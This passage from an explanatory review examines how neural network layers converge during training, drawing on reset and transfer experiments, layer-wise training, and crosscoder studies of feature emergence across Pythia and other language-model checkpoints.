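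A layer may also have helped the others to learn and then become dispensable. The reset test can't detect this, because it uses the finished versions of all the other layers. ResNet-50 networks trained with batch normalisation provide a hint of this. For many layers, resetting the weights to their values after the first epoch did more damage than resetting them to their untrained values. On CIFAR-10, the weights were also further from their starting point after one epoch than at the end of training, so they had moved partly back. To find out whether this early movement was useful, researchers would have to freeze one such layer from the start and see whether the rest of the network learned equally well.

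The main experiments used neither batch normalisation nor weight decay, which made the networks less accurate than usual. Adding both reduced the error of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 34.8% to 25.0%. The division into robust and critical layers remained clear in networks trained with these techniques.

Resets can also show when a critical layer has learned enough. Researchers can replace its final weights with those from epoch 5, 10 or 20 and look for the earliest version that works as well as the final one. Unlike a similarity curve, this test doesn't depend on how we compare activations, but it only shows how the earlier weights perform when the other layers are fully trained.

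### Copying the first layers to a new network

If early layers learn generally useful features, another network should be able to use them. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top.

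When the copied layers come from A and the new layers learn B, accuracy can fall because the features are too specialised for A. It can also fall simply because the researchers have separated layers that had adapted to each other. To measure this second effect, they made a control network whose first n layers came from the network already trained on B. The total loss then splits into two parts:

original − copy from A = (original − copy from B) + (copy from B − copy from A)

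The first bracket measures broken co-adaptation and the second measures specialisation. The original network had an accuracy of 62.5%. If, for example, the copy from B reached 60% and the copy from A 58%, broken co-adaptation would account for 2.5 points of the drop in accuracy and specialisation for 2.

| Layers copied | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Almost no loss, even when the layers came from the other task |
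| 3 to 5 | A loss mainly from broken co-adaptation, which was worst at 4 and 5 |
| 6 or 7 | A loss mainly from specialised features |

The drop in performance at the middle layers is surprising because the control network could have matched the original exactly. Its frozen layers came from the original, and the original upper layers would have fitted on top of them, but gradient descent didn't find an equally good solution again. This is a problem for the simplest version of bottom-up learning, in which early layers finish learning before late layers build on them. Here the early layers were fully trained, yet the new late layers did worse than the original ones, which had learned alongside them.

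When the researchers let the copied layers keep learning, this loss disappeared. Networks that started with layers from the other task did better than networks trained only on the target task, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% if they started with at least five copied layers. Control networks trained for just as long didn't improve in the same way, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

The benefit of copying layers from a network trained on another task depends on how similar the two tasks are. Copying and freezing seven layers reduced accuracy by about 8% when the tasks used random halves of ImageNet, but by 25% when one task used man-made objects and the other natural things. Copied layers were still better than random ones. With three or more random layers, accuracy was close to chance, although different training settings might have improved it.

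Early layers don't always transfer well either. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* used photographs from ImageNet for both tasks, so the edges and colours were similar. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) moved pretrained ResNets to a wider range of datasets, including ultrasound images. On nearly all of them, the first two layers transferred poorly, the next ones better, and the last ones poorly again. An early layer that has finished learning from photographs may therefore need more training for other kinds of images.

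### Averaging the layers of two networks

Researchers can also replace a layer with the average of the same layer in two trained networks. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* found in experiments on ResNet-18 that this does little harm when only one layer is averaged. Weights other than a layer's final ones would therefore also work, and the distance between the final weights and an earlier checkpoint can overstate how much the layer still had to learn at that checkpoint.

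A network with an early weight a, a late weight b and a loss of (1 − ab)² shows how the result depends on the combination. One trained network has a = 0.5 and b = 2, and another has a = 2 and b = 0.5, so both have a loss of 0.

| What we average in the first network | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| The late weight | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| Both weights | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
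| The early weight | 1.25 | 2 | 2.25 |

Averaging the early weight alone is worse than averaging both, because the late weight no longer compensates for it. Something similar happens in some real networks. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, moving the weights toward the other network's had a noticeable effect only in the first layer. In a small 12-layer language model, averaging single layers was mostly harmless, but some early layers caused problems when the two models had different starting weights or a low learning rate.

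The ResNet-18 layers most sensitive to a move toward the other network were also the ones Zhang and colleagues had classified as critical. Random changes of the same size did no damage, so a layer tested only in random directions can seem very tolerant.

### Training each layer with its own classifier

Layer-wise training cuts off the error signals that early layers normally receive from later ones. Each layer gets its own small classifier and learns only from that classifier's errors, then passes its output to the next layer. If early layers could learn their features without error signals from later ones, this should work as well as backpropagation through the whole network.

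*Why Layer-Wise Learning is Hard to Scale-up* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. The second column below gives the number of convolutional layers (or blocks, for ResNet-50) at each successive image resolution.

| Network | Structure | Layer-wise accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8b | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| VGG16 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 89.2% | 92.0% |
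| VGG16 with extra layers | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 85.6% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-50, rearranged | 1, 2, 8, 5 | 89.8% | 90.5% |

Layer-wise training matches ordinary training in a shallow network but falls behind in deeper ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, whose features don't yet separate the classes well. A local classifier still trains each early layer to separate cats from dogs immediately, when it would be more useful for the layer to detect edges that later layers could combine. The errors add up as more layers learn this way.

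To fix this, they shrank the feature maps sooner, so that fewer layers work at high resolution. The rearranged ResNet-50 still has 16 blocks, but only three, instead of seven, come before the last two stages. Its layer-wise accuracy rose by 4.2 points. This fits the explanation, although the change also widens the receptive fields of many layers, which could help for other reasons. Small differences in these results are also uncertain, because the paper reports layer-wise accuracies of both 62.3% and 66.1% for the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, in different tables.

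The results are consistent with backward feature correction, because the deeper networks did worse when their early layers were trained without feedback from the later ones.

### Continuing to train on new classes

All these experiments treat the end of training as a layer's final state. If the network is then trained on a new task, even a settled layer can change again. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. They tracked its features across the five stages with a crosscoder, a model that learns one shared set of features for several checkpoints.

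Each feature corresponds to a direction φ_i in a layer's activations, and its length shows how strongly the layer represents the feature. To measure how clearly later layers can read it, they compute its allocated capacity:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

The sum runs over all features in the layer, including feature i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If two features of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, each has a capacity of 0.8. If the first then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, because the other feature now interferes with it more.

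As the transformer learned new pairs of classes, its accuracy on the old ones fell. In the last layer, the features that had mattered most for the old classes lost capacity, mainly because they faded. The researchers built new output layers to match the features' changed directions, but this restored accuracy only for the first pair and barely helped the others. In the two earlier layers they examined, features gained capacity.

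Masip and colleagues note that this differs from earlier reports, including one by Yosinski and colleagues, in which early layers stay stable and forgetting occurs mainly near the output. They call their results preliminary, since the results come from one small experiment with four random starts, and a crosscoder's features can depend on how researchers train it. The two findings may also be compatible, because old early features can be good enough for a new task, as Yosinski and colleagues found by freezing layers, and still change when the layers are allowed to learn, as Masip and colleagues found.

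## Do language models develop in the same order?

Researchers could watch features form in an image network because they could make a picture of each one. A text transformer has no filters to display, and the individual numbers in a token's vector have no visible meaning, so researchers describe its features by the passages of text that activate them most.

Each layer of a plain convolutional network replaces the representation it receives, whereas each layer of a transformer adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts to a shared set of vectors. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) calls this set the residual stream. After 12 layers, a token's vector in the stream is the sum of its original vector and 24 updates, and every layer can use the updates from any earlier layer.

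The residual stream can make a late layer look more settled than it is, because it also contains the updates from earlier layers. Suppose two layers write updates of equal size in unrelated directions. The first already writes the update it will write at the end of training, but the second writes something unrelated to its final update. The sum of the two updates then has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the sum at the end of training, although the second layer has made no progress. Diehl Martinez and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each layer's updates instead of the sum.

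Public checkpoints let researchers follow language models through training. The research group EleutherAI trained all its Pythia models on the same data in the same order, according to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025). Each has 154 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000, with about 2 million tokens per step. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 for a one-billion-parameter version trained on 4 trillion tokens.

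### Parts of speech before topics

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) studied the order in which a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia acquires linguistic information. They also trained networks called taggers, each of which predicted only one property of the next word, such as its part of speech or its topic (which of 100 articles it came from). After every epoch, they used SVCCA to compare the language model with the finished taggers. A model that represents parts of speech should resemble a network that learned only to predict them.

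The model's recurrent layers resembled the part-of-speech tagger most, and learned parts of speech early. Their similarity to the topic tagger was the slowest to stabilise. This order is plausible because nearby words often reveal a word's part of speech, whereas a topic depends on words scattered through the text, which an LSTM must learn to retain. But the model resembled the topic tagger less than it resembled a tagger trained on shuffled topics, so the similarity is weak evidence that the model represented topics at all. Biderman and colleagues summarise the study as showing that models learn syntax before semantics, which is broader than the study's main claim about parts of speech and topics.

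Saphra and Lopez expected their network to learn parts of speech first because earlier studies had found parts of speech in lower layers and semantic categories in higher ones, and Raghu and colleagues had found that lower layers converged first. Their network did learn parts of speech early, but its lower layer converged slightly after the upper one. They suggest that their much larger training set may explain the difference from Raghu and colleagues' result.

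Tenney, Das and Pavlick described a similar order across the layers of BERT in 2019. Their title, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, refers to the traditional sequence of steps in language software, from parts of speech through sentence structure to meaning. This is the order of layers in a trained model, so it doesn't show whether the early layers learned parts of speech first.

### How an induction head works

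Some mechanisms in a later layer can't work until an earlier layer has learned something. The best-known example is the induction head. If a story has mentioned "Ada Quill" and the name "Ada" comes up again, the head helps the model predict "Quill", even if the full name never occurred in training.

```
position         1     2      3       4       5     6     7
token            Ada   Quill  opened  the     door  when  Ada
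token before it  -     Ada    Quill   opened  the   door  when
```

The process needs two attention heads in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head looks one position back from every token and writes what it finds into the stream. Position 2 now holds both "Quill" and the information that "Ada" came before it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at position 7 forms a query for tokens that came after "Ada". The key at position 2 matches this query.
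3. The induction head copies "Quill" from position 2 to position 7, which raises the model's score for "Quill" as the next token.

Biderman and colleagues recount that Olsson and colleagues discovered in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly early in training. In the linear network with one hidden layer, each layer learned slowly while the other was weak. A similar dependence may be one reason induction heads form so suddenly, since an induction head has nothing useful to match until the previous-token head works. The earlier layer must therefore learn part of its function first, but it doesn't have to finish learning before the later layer starts.

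### One list of features for several checkpoints

A researcher who trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint gets a separate list of features each time, with no guarantee that feature 12 in one list corresponds to feature 12 in the next. A crosscoder learns a single list for all the checkpoints at once. It works as follows:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record one layer's activations, a_c(x) for checkpoint c and token x.
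2. Multiply each checkpoint's activations by its own encoder matrix, E_c, and add up the results. An activation function then gives one shared list of feature activations, f(x), most of which are zero.
3. Multiply this list by a separate decoder matrix, D_c, for each checkpoint to reconstruct that checkpoint's activations.
4. Adjust all the matrices to make the reconstructions accurate while using few features.

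Without the constant bias terms, the calculation is

f(x) = σ(Σ_c E_c a_c(x))

â_c(x) = D_c f(x)

loss = Σ_c ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i,c‖

where d_i,c is the decoder's direction for feature i at checkpoint c, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalises active features.

The length of d_i,c shows how strongly a feature is present at a checkpoint. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on some word, and its decoder direction has length 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 1.5 at the last one. The feature then contributes a vector of length 0.2 to the early reconstruction and 3 to the late one. The last term of the loss penalizes the length of every decoder direction, so training shrinks a feature's direction at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help with reconstruction.

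A feature can be present without affecting the model's answers. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore also estimates how the answers change when a feature is set to zero. Suppose a model continues "The octopi" with "have" at a probability of 0.6 and "has" at 0.2. Without the feature, both probabilities are 0.4. The logarithm of the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's rises from −1.10 to 0, so the feature's effect is 1.10. The relative indirect effect is the size of this effect at one checkpoint divided by the total across all checkpoints. For example, effects of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 at three checkpoints become shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

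The researchers estimate the effects from gradients, then check them by removing features. In one comparison of two early Pythia checkpoints, the shares had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the results of removal, compared with 0.32 for a similar ratio based on decoder lengths. The shares ignore the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another appears to play the same role at both.

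### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They tested the features on subject–verb agreement. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion. The main crosscoder for Pythia compared the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, which correspond to roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. These are some of its features, with their share of the effect at each checkpoint:

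| What activates the feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model first relied largely on particular words and word pieces, and later on grammatical categories. The checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens shared many of the most important features, but new ones continued to appear after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period. In BLOOM, many early features belonged to a single language, such as a detector for the main verb in English, while later ones often covered the same construction in several languages. Hindi and Arabic, whose agreement rules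 are more complex, shared fewer features with the other languages.

The crosscoder reproduced the early checkpoints better than the final one. Replacing the layer's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token therefore fell by 3%, 15% and 42%. The paper's discussion mentions increases of about 0.35 for widely separated checkpoints, which understates the largest one. Reconstruction errors do less damage to early checkpoints because those already predict poorly, but the list of features clearly misses part of what the finished model computes.

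Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features in more detail, using 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most features in the middle layers belonged to one of two groups. Some were present in the random starting network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. Most features also changed direction around that step, ending up nearly at right angles to their old directions.

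Most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Eleven of those checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21, or 66%. Most features therefore survived almost to the end.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was modest. Ge and colleagues asked a language model to rate 100 features from simple to complex, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so differences in complexity account for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. The order was clearer between two specific kinds of feature. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features that detect repeated patterns, as induction heads do, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

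This seems late for a mechanism that forms early in training. Perhaps the induction heads appear first and the model takes much longer to develop separate features for the many kinds of text where those heads are useful. The crosscoder also covers only one layer, so it could miss versions of these features that appear earlier in training in other layers.

Ge and colleagues connected features with behaviour by examining sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". The model needs the second kind to match the verb to "teachers" instead of "desk". Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance in each of their tasks.

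Other studies have also found features that persist or appear at particular times. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026) identified about 50 features with stable histories in two small Pythia models and argue that the rest of the representation is organised around them. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (*The Birth of Knowledge*, 2025) used sparse autoencoders and found that features for various subjects emerged at clear thresholds of training time and model size.

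A feature's apparent history can depend on which checkpoints are used to train the crosscoder. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used crosscoders on the matrix that turns Pythia's final vectors into scores for the next token. In the one-billion-parameter model, 24.1% of the features peaked early and then decayed. With a new crosscoder trained only on checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share fell to 0.02%. Looking at only the later part of the original histories still gave 25.4%, so the shorter period can't explain the drop. The new crosscoder had divided the same weights into different features. A result like Ge and colleagues' group of fading features should therefore be tested with several choices of checkpoints.

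### A small network for word pairs

Ge and colleagues suggest that their models learned word statistics before forming most of their features. Early in training, the models' predictions quickly approached the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, consistent with Belrose and colleagues' results. The loss was then close to the lowest value achievable using these frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues compare this sequence to the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, but the comparison adds little support because Saxe and colleagues dispute the second phase.

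A model keeps what it has learned about word pairs when it moves on to more complex patterns. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest set of weights in a transformer that could predict the next token from the current one alone. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a mask, with one number between 0 and 1 for each weight. The loss was lower when the predictions were closer to the bigram frequencies and when the mask kept fewer weights. During training, the numbers moved toward 0 or 1, until each weight was either removed or kept.

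About 10 million weights were enough to get close to the best result, whatever the size of the model. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, a subnetwork with just 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings assigned tokens negative log probabilities that had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a true bigram model. Removing such a subnetwork severely damaged the full model's predictions, so the full model still relied on it.

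The largest share of these weights was in the feed-forward part of the first layer. This makes sense because a bigram prediction needs only the current token, which is already available there. In the full models too, the first layer turned the vectors sharply away from the current token and toward predictions of the next one.

The subnetwork was most compact around step 4,000, when 500,000 weights gave a correlation of 0.949. The full model's predictions had most resembled bigram frequencies more than 2,000 steps earlier. By step 143,000, the same number of weights gave a correlation of only 0.919, and the subnetwork had spread further into other layers, with 17.9% of its weights in attention. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model reuses some of the weights for more subtle predictions. If so, the first layer learned a useful function early and then kept changing.

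The concentration in the first layer also appeared at step 0, before any training. Training a mask can find useful combinations among random weights, particularly when researchers supply token vectors from a trained model, so the concentration may partly reflect the architecture and the search method. But the subnetworks from early in training matched bigram frequencies less well, so training improved them.

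### Which transformer layers settle first?

Diehl Martinez and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with the earlier work on image networks. They used CKA to compare each layer's updates with those at the last checkpoint in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Early layers approached their final state first in every model. In the largest model, nearly all layers settled within the first 20% of training. By then, its average similarity was about 0.8 for the feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention, compared with around 0.5 in the two smallest models.

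They also looked for an explanation in the effective rank of each layer's weights, which they calculate from the singular values σ_k:

ER = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, and two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. Layers whose weights and gradients used more of the available directions generally converged faster. For the weights, this correlation was strong in the attention layers of all five models but weak in the feed-forward layers of the larger ones. The correlation doesn't show that a higher rank makes a layer converge faster.

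Early layers also settle first by other measures. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that Pythia's earliest layers changed very little after the first phase of training, while the middle layers changed most. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), the first layer's attention weights approached their final direction before those of later layers. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the spread of weights settled more slowly in the deeper layers of a small GPT-2-style model, although a layer's features can change while the spread of its weights stays the same.

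Part of this order may again arise because some features exist before training. In the smaller Pythia model that Ge and colleagues studied, this was true of most features in the first two layers. This is possible because many features in early layers respond to a single token, and tokens have different vectors even when those vectors are random.

Other studies found late layers settling or specialising early:

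- *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) measured how symmetric the combined query and key weights are, meaning how far a match from one token to another implies an equal match in the other direction. In models that read text in both directions, late layers were more symmetric and converged faster than early ones.
- *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* estimated how many dimensions each layer's activations used. Shortly before the models learned a task, this number fell to a minimum, and it fell furthest in the layers nearest the output. In one eight-layer model, the first layer used about 14.8 dimensions at that point and the last only 2.3. The last layer stayed compressed afterwards, while the middle layers recovered. The paper calls this a top-down process, but these numbers show how far each layer was compressed, not which layer changed first.
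- *Learning Less Is More* (2026) argues that attention in upper layers can specialise too soon, before the lower layers have built stable features, and that this harms training. If an attention head must choose between two tokens and gives one of them a weight of 0.99, the gradient that could change its choice contains the factor 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. With equal weights, the factor is 0.25. The head can therefore appear to have settled when it is merely slow to correct an early mistake.

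*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by contrast, found no clear order among the layers. Its measures of how activations spread over different directions went through the same three phases at all the depths it examined.

These results need not conflict, because the studies define "settled" differently. Those that follow activations or weights toward their final state mostly support bottom-up convergence, while symmetry and the number of dimensions can stabilise even as the features themselves change. When a whole model seems to settle also depends on the measure. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that the relations between similar inputs in Pythia were close to their final form after about 4% of training, whereas the overall shape of the representation took about 25%.

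CKA can match the wrong layers in transformers. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on copies of GPT-2. For the small version of GPT-2, CKA was right 69% of the time and SVCCA 50%. ITDA, which describes each layer by a set of example activations and compares the sets, was right 88% of the time. The test doesn't follow a training run, but it suggests that researchers should use more than one measure to confirm the order in which Pythia's layers develop.

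The timing of the broader changes is better established. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty Pythia training runs with different model sizes and random starts. Apart from a few unusual runs, measures of performance and representation generally began to change around step 1,000 and levelled off near step 10,000. The burst of new features around step 1,000 is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular random start, though it could depend on Pythia's data and learning rates.

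The order of development is harder to determine in the largest models. Crosscoders need activations from every checkpoint they compare, so the computing resources they require grow with both the number of checkpoints and the size of the model, and Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties beyond 7 billion parameters. The models in these studies have at most about 13 billion parameters, while open models with hundreds of billions already existed when Diehl Martinez and colleagues published in 2024. In their experiments, more of the late layers settled early in larger models. If that trend continues, early and late layers could settle at nearly the same time in a large model, but measurements on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters can't show whether it does.
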